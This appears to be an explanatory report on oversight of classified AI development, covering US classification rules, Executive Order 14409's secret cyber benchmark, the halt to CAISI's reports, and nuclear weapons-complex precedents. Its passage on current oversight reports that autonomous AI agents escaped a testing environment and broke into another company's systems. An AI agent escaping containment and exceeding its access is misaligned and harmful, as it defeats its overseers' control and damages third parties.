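# Oversight and accountability of AI development conducted under classification

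## What classification hides, and who may still look

Oversight of classified AI development means checking work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, once a government has made that work secret. Private companies build most of these models today without classification, and researchers, journalists, courts, customers and legislators can see some of what the companies do. Governments have begun to classify some of the testing. In June 2026 the White House told agencies, in Executive Order 14409, to develop a classified process for assessing advanced cyber capabilities. A frontier project run wholly in secret is still something that people propose or fear.

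### Levels, clearance and need-to-know

Presidents, more than Congress, write the American rules on secrecy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2022), Congress has legislated on some aspects, but executive orders have more often determined who may classify information, at what level, and who may read it. The report cites classification orders going back to 1940. It also quotes a Supreme Court passage saying that the president's power to control such information comes from the Constitution and doesn't depend on Congress granting it, though lawyers dispute how far that power goes. A president could therefore change most of the rules below by signing a new order.

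The governing order is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under it an official may classify a piece of information only if four things hold:

- the official has the authority to classify;
- the government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it;
- the information falls into one of eight subject categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems;
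- the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The classification level depends on the harm expected from disclosure. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage" to national security, Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". Officials who have real doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and they must not classify the information if they have real doubt that it needs classifying. They must also set a date or event for declassification, in most cases within 25 years.

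The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. This ban is hard to enforce. People who already hold the information may challenge its classification, and an appeals panel can hear their challenges. Outsiders may ask for a declassification review or complain to the Information Security Oversight Office, the small body in the National Archives that supervises the system, but they first have to suspect that the information exists. If a record's existence is itself classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record.

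To read classified information, a person must have a clearance (an official finding of eligibility up to a stated level), sign a nondisclosure agreement, and need the information for their work. The last requirement is called need-to-know. Because of it, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarine noise is not entitled to read Top Secret files about AI.

Agencies enforce need-to-know through compartmentation, which divides a program so that cleared people in one part cannot see the others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) explains that a compartment is a further restriction within a classification level. It is therefore not a rank above Top Secret. In a secret AI project, the people who train a model, the people who test it and the people who know its intended use might all sit in separate compartments,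 and they could all miss a hazard that shows only when someone combines their knowledge.

### Special access programs

The strictest form of compartmentation is the special access program, which has a named access list and controls beyond those of ordinary clearance. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials and their principal deputies may create one: the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments. They may do so only if a statute requires it or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it. Intelligence agencies call their equivalent controlled access programs. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) restricts access to the minimum number of people necessary, each of whom must contribute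 to running or overseeing the program.

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines categories of programs by how much the department may disclose about them. The department may disclose that an acknowledged program exists, but the program's technologies, materials and techniques stay classified. It may not reveal even the existence of an unacknowledged program to anyone not authorized to know. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress after determining that the reporting would harm national security.

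The exemption comes from a statute. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the defense committees of Congress and 30 days have passed. The same section long required annual reports on each program's cost and milestones, but that requirement ended in December 2021, according to a note to the Code. The secretary of defense may omit information from the required reports, case by case, but must then give it to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists says eight legislators may learn of a waived program. The Pentagon's 2024 rules are slightly broader. They give access to the chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager of each defense and intelligence committee, within that committee's jurisdiction. Anyone else in Congress needs approval from the secretary or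 deputy secretary.

The U.S. Code requires certain departments outside the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on each special access program. For agencies that this requirement does not cover, another section requires notice to congressional leaders, a 30-day wait, and a briefing before the agency spends any money on such a program.

### Restricted Data, and whether secrecy could reach private AI

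Executive Order 13526 covers information that the government owns, controls, produces or pays someone to produce. It does not cover a model that a company trains with its own money on its own computers, however dangerous the model, but it would cover the same company's work as a contractor on a government project.

Information about nuclear weapons is classified under a different rule. The Atomic Energy Act makes it Restricted Data, which lawyers call "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, without an official's decision. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the act as the nearest precedent for classifying AI research, including research done outside government, but they also explain why it would be hard to copy. Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Courts would probably treat a ban on publishing research as a classic prior restraint on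 speech, which they presume unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government could impose secrecy on frontier AI more easily through contracts than through a new born-secret category.

### The case for secrecy

The plainest reason to classify AI development is to prevent theft. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a rival state that steals one avoids the expense. Executive Order 14409, in the text that Lawfare published, lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among its aims. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use even ordinary query access to extract a model's training data or to distill the model, which means training an imitation on its answers.

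Some findings are dangerous to disclose, including details that would help someone build a weapon. If testers discover that a model can break into a power company's network, a full account of how it did so would also help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for much more outside scrutiny of AI companies but accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. It recommends that auditors read the sensitive material under tight restrictions and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

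Tests of dangerous capabilities need protection too. Once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune the model to them. A good score is then weak evidence of what the model can do. An examiner who wants to keep using a test has to keep it private, whether or not it is classified.

Withholding a scientific result seems to have helped in one case from nuclear history. Mark and Scher recount that physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers before the United States had a bomb project with official secrecy. One of the papers reported that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

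The American silence protected something only because the German measurement was wrong. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told a House subcommittee that software vulnerabilities, by contrast, are often found by several people independently. AI tools make them easier to find, so keeping them secret brings less and less advantage while the systems stay unrepaired. Whether secrecy would protect an AI advance therefore depends on how soon others would reach it unaided. Secrecy is easy to justify for model files and test questions, which a rival cannot simply rediscover. It is harder to justify for a general training method, and harder still for a safety flaw that other developers share. Officials who classify too much also keep warnings from people who could act on them.

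### Who watches frontier AI today

Outside scrutiny of frontier AI is limited even without classification. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give outsiders more access, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The breach also did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on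 frontier developers, which limits "critical safety incidents" to narrow categories built around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

Those terms were bad, but outsiders know what they were, and three academics could criticize them in print. If the same thing had happened inside an unacknowledged program, the public might not have learned that the model existed.

| Who looks today | What they work with now | What they would have under classification |
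|---|---|---|
| Developers, through published safety reports | Their own tests, as far as they choose to publish | The tests, but the public gets only what the government clears for release |
| Outside evaluators | Query access, sometimes more by contract | Nothing, unless they hold a clearance and a need-to-know |
| Academics | Released models and papers | The same as evaluators; unclassified research stays open to them |
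| Employees who speak out | Direct knowledge and a choice of audience | Direct knowledge of their own compartment, and official channels only |
| The press | Documents, products, people willing to talk | Official releases and leaks |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties can demand from each other | Less, since the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out |
| Legislators | Hearings, letters, public testimony | Full committee access for a minority; for waived programs, a handful |

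Customers drop out as well, since nobody outside the government can try a model that nobody sells.

Employees are the hardest group to categorize because they can still see the work, or one compartment of it, but are no longer free to describe it. A federal statute requires that certain nondisclosure agreements not bar disclosures to Congress. Yet the Pentagon's 2024 policy bars contractors and their employees from giving special access program material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the Pentagon's central office for these programs. An AI company working in such a program would be a contractor, so its engineers would need good legal advice before contacting Congress.

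Companies can already withhold training data and internal tests as trade secrets. Guariglia worries that if the government also classifies this material, plaintiffs, independent auditors and the people affected by the system will be unable to see it, and errors and illegal uses may never come to light. His statement deals mainly with surveillance, but his reasoning also applies to building models, where the trade secrets are, if anything, more valuable.

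### What an overseer needs

A formal right to look is not worth much by itself. Brundage and colleagues base their proposal for AI audits on access, expertise and independence. An overseer meant to prevent harm, not only describe it, also needs power.

- Access to the facts: Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.
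- Expertise to judge them: a committee chair who hears about a waived AI program cannot bring in a machine-learning specialist from the committee's staff unless the secretary of defense or the deputy agrees.
- Independence from the program: an auditor who hopes for next year's fee from the same company has a reason to go easy on it.
- Power to force a change: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a reactor its operating license, whereas the researchers at OpenAI's offices could only write a report.

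How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what each could see. When the task was to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. When the task was to catch a developer passing off a false response as the model's own, internal access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, some access to the model's internal calculations was crucial, but deeper access added little. The fairness and manipulation experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the results do not establish how much access to a frontier model a government should require. They do suggest that a cleared evaluator who can only query a model could do some jobs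 well but would be poorly equipped to catch a developer faking the model's responses, the job that matters most when the people running a program have something to hide.

Classification also gives the executive branch control over access. An agency head or a delegate decides who is eligible, so an overseer from outside the program usually needs the approval of the government that runs it. This applies even to the Information Security Oversight Office. For the most sensitive special access programs, an agency head may limit the office's access to its director.

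## Classified testing of commercial AI models in the United States since June 2026

Since June 2026, the US government has classified part of its own testing of frontier AI models. It has not published other parts of the testing arrangement, though they are unclassified. Companies still build the models privately, and the government has not classified that work.

Some classified testing was possible before June 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that support testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. *Controlling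 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests. CAISI published some findings, but the agreements did not require it to.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, built secrecy into the testing. It also gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

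### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set up the scheme. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

The departments had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, or roughly how useful a model would be to a hacker. They may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

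They also had to decide how capable a model must be before the government designates it a "covered frontier model". The order sets no numerical threshold or criteria, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not define the term.

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, but "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered.

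A developer can ask whether a model under development meets the definition, but the order does not require such a request for a designation. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, as saying that a developer that declines to join the program can still have its model labeled, and cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court. The order attaches no duty to the label, which weakens Koopman's complaint, though another agency could later treat the label as a reason to act.

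A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when those partners get the model, and they may get it well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period. An earlier draft, which Trump refused to sign, had a 90-day period. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the institute, warned that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

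The government and the developer together choose which organizations get early access as trusted partners, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

Under a disclaimer, nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section and does not limit powers the government holds under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

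### What the order leaves out

The order does not require anyone to report on the tests to Congress, an inspector general or the public. It does not give the number of models the government has reviewed or require anyone to disclose it. Congressional committees and inspectors general keep their ordinary powers over the agencies involved, but they would have to ask about the tests on their own initiative. Congress requires notice of special access programs, but nothing in the order makes the benchmark one.

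The order also does not require the developer to fix anything or the government to warn anyone after a bad result, such as an NSA finding that a model can break into well-defended networks. Bearman wanted the framework to set clear expectations for how companies would act on findings before releasing a model further.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that helps people make biological weapons, or that speeds up AI research with little human involvement, could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Bearman argued for including these areas. Joe O'Brien raised the separate problem that companies use their most capable models internally first, sometimes for a long time, and never release some of them. The order refers to models "under development", so a company could volunteer such a model for designation. But the access period is counted back from the date of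 a planned release to partners, and a model kept in-house has no such date.

That gap matters because of the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face in July. The breach involved an unreleased model (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The departments finished the voluntary framework on time. It sets the terms on which developers hand over models, and the White House has shared it only with the participating companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the final version with a group of companies. The group included those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Axios' *White House plans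 to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the talks who said the White House did not plan to release the framework publicly. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified, not the framework, though some commentary conflates the two. A White House official effectively conceded to Axios that the framework is unclassified, saying that the government need not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they are unclassified.

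| Part of the arrangement | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Classified by the order | Cleared officials; developers and researchers may get assessments "as appropriate" |
| Threshold | Classified, according to Axios | Cleared officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Framework | Unpublished, apparently unclassified | Officials and participating companies |
| Names of covered models | Unpublished | Not known |
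| Names of trusted partners and the rules for choosing them | Unpublished | Not known |

Because the framework is unclassified, the White House could publish it without a declassification review or give it to congressional staff who hold no clearance. But the safeguards in the classification rules do not apply to it, so officials who decline to publish it do not have to identify any damage from disclosure or set a date for its release.

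The framework's text is not available, so outsiders know about it only through leaks and cannot check the details. Nolan's sources described it as covering closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, without a clear definition of either phrase. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible, and a mix of administration officials will run the review instead of a single agency. During the review, the models are to sit in high-security environments that log access in detail. Nolan also relays a report that employees, which she takes to mean the company's own staff, would have limited access to the models. If she is right, the review would briefly restrict internal use, which O'Brien thought the order might miss.

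The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. This exempts the strongest Chinese releases, which Nolan says worry Washington most. The exclusion may also hurt American companies that publish their weights, since customers could come to prefer products that look government-approved. Smaller companies that were not part of the discussions cannot judge how the rules affect them.

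Trusted-partner status also has commercial value. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A bank or utility that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool and get a head start on its competitors. Without published criteria, a company the government rejects cannot tell whether it failed a security test or lacked connections.

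### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Journal's account, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue evaluating models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

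Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's involvement and praised its cybersecurity expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that publication is useful. CAISI had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and businesses and researchers could use those findings to avoid unsafe products. Publication also helps private evaluators improve their methods.

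Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary on August 13 to ask why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why it had lost two directors in a few months (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He requested answers by September 1. He was particularly concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed it to publish such findings as appropriate.

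Khanna's letter also contains evidence that the halt was not total. It cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published in July, a month after the reported instruction. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The pause may have had exceptions, or officials may have been deciding case by case. The second possibility should worry an overseer more, because officials could release unfavorable findings about Chinese models and withhold those about American ones, though the record does not show that they did so.

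### The NSA as tester and customer

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that he described talks with several unnamed companies about the voluntary testing. He did not say whether the program was fully running, or whether any developer had given the NSA a model before its public release. Almost three months after the order, the public did not know whether the main program under it had tested any models.

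Kosiba also said that rapid improvement in AI had pushed the NSA to buy and field the technology faster, and that human review would keep its use within the law. A national security memorandum of June 5 likewise aims to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The NSA was already using frontier models, and in June some of its offices lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the government, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

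An agency that wants a model for its own operations is not a neutral judge of it. The NSA has good reason to measure a model's offensive capability accurately, because it would like to use that capability. It has less reason to publicize a weakness it could exploit, or to press for a delay in releasing a tool its analysts are waiting for. Its assessments may still be right, and few other bodies could make them as well, but somebody without the same interest should be able to read them.

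Even less is publicly known about the Treasury's role. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the department as co-leader of both the benchmark and the framework, but finds little public information on which of its offices do the work or what capacity they have.

### How voluntary the scheme is

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is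 voluntary only in name.

Critics from other parts of the political spectrum agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan's readers to expect something more burdensome than the Biden administration's rules and called the result a de facto licensing regime. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes the same charge but welcomes the cut from 90 days to 30.

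OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government asked for a limited launch and that the company complied. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, infers that OpenAI complied out of fear, which is reasonable given the timing. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It objects that nobody outside the executive branch can review how the president uses that power. It imagines an administration that gives one political party's committee early access to a model and refuses the other, or that holds back one company's release while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but under the present rules the public would learn of such a decision only if a participant disclosed it.

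The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because OpenAI announced it. Export controls on a product already in use are hard to hide. But the public might never learn of a private request made during the 30-day review to a company that has signed a nondisclosure agreement and wants to stay on good terms with the government.

### The case for keeping it private

Supporters of the arrangement can cite the general reasons for keeping dangerous findings and test questions secret. They can also point out that a developer who knew the exact threshold could train or present a model to score just below it. Rosen called the combination of classified benchmarks, designation and closer work with industry an important step toward a more systematic approach to frontier security risks. The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement could help find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse earlier. It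 also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short, and says that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for hackers.

A Semafor columnist defends the scheme on more unusual grounds. He grants that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody would accept them for drugs or cars. But he thinks no real method for certifying models as safe exists yet, so the government is not hiding one. In his view, the scheme mainly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

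If he is right, the secrecy is easier to defend, but the public should not treat a completed review as a sign that a model is safe. His argument supports classifying test questions, detailed results and perhaps the threshold. The White House has also withheld the rules on who may become a trusted partner, which officials conduct the review, and how long they keep a model, and his argument does little to justify that. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this objection in August when it called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public that only the companies were able to read. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a proposal to keep the classified assessment, add an independent one and publish the partner criteria.

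Some legislators object to where the scheme sits within government as well as to its secrecy. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as ad hoc. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, said that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

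### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 the president moved AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies by announcing a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (An order of September 29 had required executive agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a job that extends to broad domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton is a corporate lawyer by training and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so his appointment doesn't by itself mean that the work will be secret.

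The White House has released little about the group. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's reported charter names three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The group is to study risks to finance, energy, transport, water and other services, and to report on civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a law would fill a gap, but a notice sent only to the government would not inform the public.

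The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Neither the Hindustan Times nor Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* mentions any requirement that the group send the report to Congress or publish it. Outlook India also cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Trahan complained that the group lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

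On December 3, members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have independent board committees meet by that date to review their compliance. These target dates apply only to the companies' own controls, not to the government's classified testing.

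## Safety without an outside regulator: the nuclear weapons complex

The United States has already run one large and dangerous technical industry in secret. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over from the wartime Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947. It produced plutonium and uranium for weapons, set the safety rules for its own plants, and decided what the public could read about the results.

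Congress later separated the regulator from the operator, but only for civilian nuclear power. According to the Department of Energy's *The September 1957 Rocky Flats Fire*, a guide to the records of that accident, Congress split the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ran no reactors, licensed industrial and commercial users. Another agency took over the weapons program, which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. Weapons plants therefore had to satisfy a department that was also waiting for their output.

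Companies ran the plants under contract. Buffer (2003) writes in *Beyond the Buildings at the place called “Rocky Flats”* that the contractors' profit there depended on subjective performance ratings and that the government protected them from most financial risks. The contractors probably had more to gain from pleasing the government than to lose from an accident.

### Hanford's iodine

Hanford, in southeast Washington State, was the Manhattan Project's plutonium factory. Its reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, and workers dissolved the used fuel in acid to get the plutonium out. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive gas, which went up the stacks and settled on the surrounding land. The body collects iodine in the thyroid gland.

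The simplest protection against iodine-131 is to wait, because half of it decays every eight days. If the fuel cools for 16 days before anyone dissolves it, a quarter of the iodine remains. After 90 days, less than a thousandth remains. During the war, the government wanted plutonium too urgently to wait that long. The *ACHRE Report* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994, puts the release between 1944 and 1947 at nearly 685,000 curies. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) The Health Physics Society (2004) reported a later estimate of 740,000 curies for the whole period from 1944 to 1957, so nearly all of the release happened in the first few years.

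The AEC then cut the releases. Soon after starting work, it set up a panel to review safety at its plants, and the panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". The chair of a working group on stack gases went further and argued that no limit above zero was satisfactory while the risk estimates were so uncertain. Hanford let its fuel cool for longer, timed its releases to suit the weather, and from 1948 fitted equipment to catch iodine. By 1949 daily emissions were a thousandth of their wartime highs. No outside regulator demanded this and the public knew nothing about it, so a secret program can reduce a hazard when its own staff measure it and its managers want it reduced.

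This effort did not include the people living nearby. During the war the contractor, DuPont, proposed a practice evacuation, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused because a drill would have broken the project's security. In 1946 Hanford's scientists sent a biologist, Karl Herde, to nearby farms to measure how much iodine was reaching the animals. He posed as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture, and two security agents escorted him. He took the measurements by holding his detector to the animals' thyroids when the owners were looking elsewhere, and the farmers did not learn what the measurements were for.

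Officials sometimes had both security and public relations reasons for secrecy. In 1954 Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, warned that he might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. He and others worried about the public reaction, and there was also concern that an adversary could use contamination figures to work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. Hanford published no figures and no warning about contaminated fish until many years later. Its plutonium output was a military secret, but Hanford could have warned people not to eat the fish without publishing any figures.

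### The Green Run

In September 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Air Force wanted to estimate Soviet plutonium production from the gases the plants released, and it practiced at Hanford. But Hanford's emissions had fallen so low that instruments on aircraft could not detect them more than two miles away. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which by then ran the site, agreed to release more gas.

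Early on December 3, operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, although 90 to 100 days was common. They also did not use the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine. Roughly 8,000 curies of iodine went up the stack. This was about 1 percent of what Hanford had released in its worst years, 1945 to 1947, but almost certainly more than it released on any other day.

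The planners had specified weather that would dilute the gas before it reached the ground. Although those conditions did not occur, Jack Healy, who worked in the division responsible for radiological safety, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The plume hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity on vegetation reached 400 times the level that scientists then considered safe for livestock over the long term, and in animal thyroids it reached about 80 times the permitted limit.

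Parker judged the risk to staff negligible, but after the release he wrote that his safety divisions would resist a repeat. Scientists did not yet understand that people, especially children, take in most of their iodine-131 by drinking milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Healy thought Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

It's unclear what the government gained from the Green Run. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work omit it, and a 1952 AEC report on intelligence methods mentions it only in a list of times a particular instrument was used.

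The Green Run release stayed classified for 37 years, until 1986. The Advisory Committee accepted that its purpose had to be secret, since the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures. But it distinguished between concealing the purpose or technical methods of a hazardous activity and concealing the fact that people are at risk. The government gave notice of many atomic bomb tests while keeping the bomb's design secret. The committee did not claim to know whether a warning would have been possible for the Green Run. The same distinction could apply to a secret AI project, which might announce that a model had escaped its controls without explaining how.

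### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. On the evening of September 11, 1957, two guards smelled burning rubber and found flames coming from a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Plutonium scrap had apparently caught fire by itself.

The Department of Energy guide describes a series of safety decisions that made the fire worse. Designers had left out sprinklers partly because water could spread contamination or start a nuclear chain reaction. The gloveboxes contained a lot of flammable Plexiglas, and the exhaust air passed through a bank of 620 combustible filters. Heat detectors in the filters should have sounded an alarm and shut off the fans, but staff had blocked them to "eliminate operating difficulties". During the fire, staff ran the fans at high speed to clear the air in the room, and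 the draft fed the flames. Firefighters spent ten minutes dressing and arguing over whether water was safe. Water worked after carbon dioxide failed, but burning gases had already reached the filters. The exhaust system exploded, and dark smoke rose from the stack.

Nobody died or was seriously injured. Monitors suspected plutonium at three places outside the plant. A few weeks later the plant's director of health physics called the contamination negligible "for all practical purposes".

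The investigating committee consisted of one AEC fire engineer and officials from the contractor, Dow Chemical. It sensibly recommended removing flammable materials from the gloveboxes, using flame-resistant filters and improving the sprinklers. The AEC sped up the replacement of the filters and paid for research on safer gloveboxes, but it could not decide what to do about sprinklers.

In May 1969, twelve years after the first investigation, a larger fire broke out. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*, oily rags flecked with plutonium ignited, and the fire spread through other flammable materials still in a building that contained 7,641 pounds of plutonium. The roof held, partly by luck. General Edward Giller of the AEC told Congress the next year that the fire had come close to contaminating hundreds of square miles.

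Most of the plutonium in the soil outside the fence probably came from leaking waste drums. For a nearby city, *Offsite Human Health Risk Assessment Findings from Rocky Flats* (Hawley and Boyer, 2014) reviewed the evidence. Between 1958 and 1969 the plant kept more than 3,500 drums of contaminated waste outdoors. Many corroded and leaked, and the wind carried the contaminated soil east.

Outsiders found some of this contamination themselves. Westword's *Bombs Away* recounts that after the 1969 fire, scientists independent of the AEC sampled the soil and found plutonium at more than 200 times the normal level for Colorado. They didn't need a security clearance to collect or test the soil, but a dangerous flaw in a secret AI model would leave no comparable evidence for outsiders to collect.

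The public knew about the contamination but could not stop production. Thousands of people protested in the 1970s and homeowners sued in the 1980s, but production stopped only after the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the site on June 6, 1989. The investigators came from outside the department that owned the plant, and they had environmental laws to enforce and a judge's warrant. News From The States reports that the warrant alleged violations of several of these laws between 1980 and 1988, when the contractor, by then Rockwell, and federal officials had falsely claimed compliance. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten counts, including violations of the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

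### Fernald and Savannah River

Fernald, near Cincinnati, processed uranium for the other weapons plants. In the mid-1980s its neighbors learned that the plant had been releasing uranium dust into the air and that uranium had reached some private wells. They sued the contractor, National Lead of Ohio, but the Department of Energy paid the $78 million settlement in 1989, so here too the contractor escaped most of the cost.

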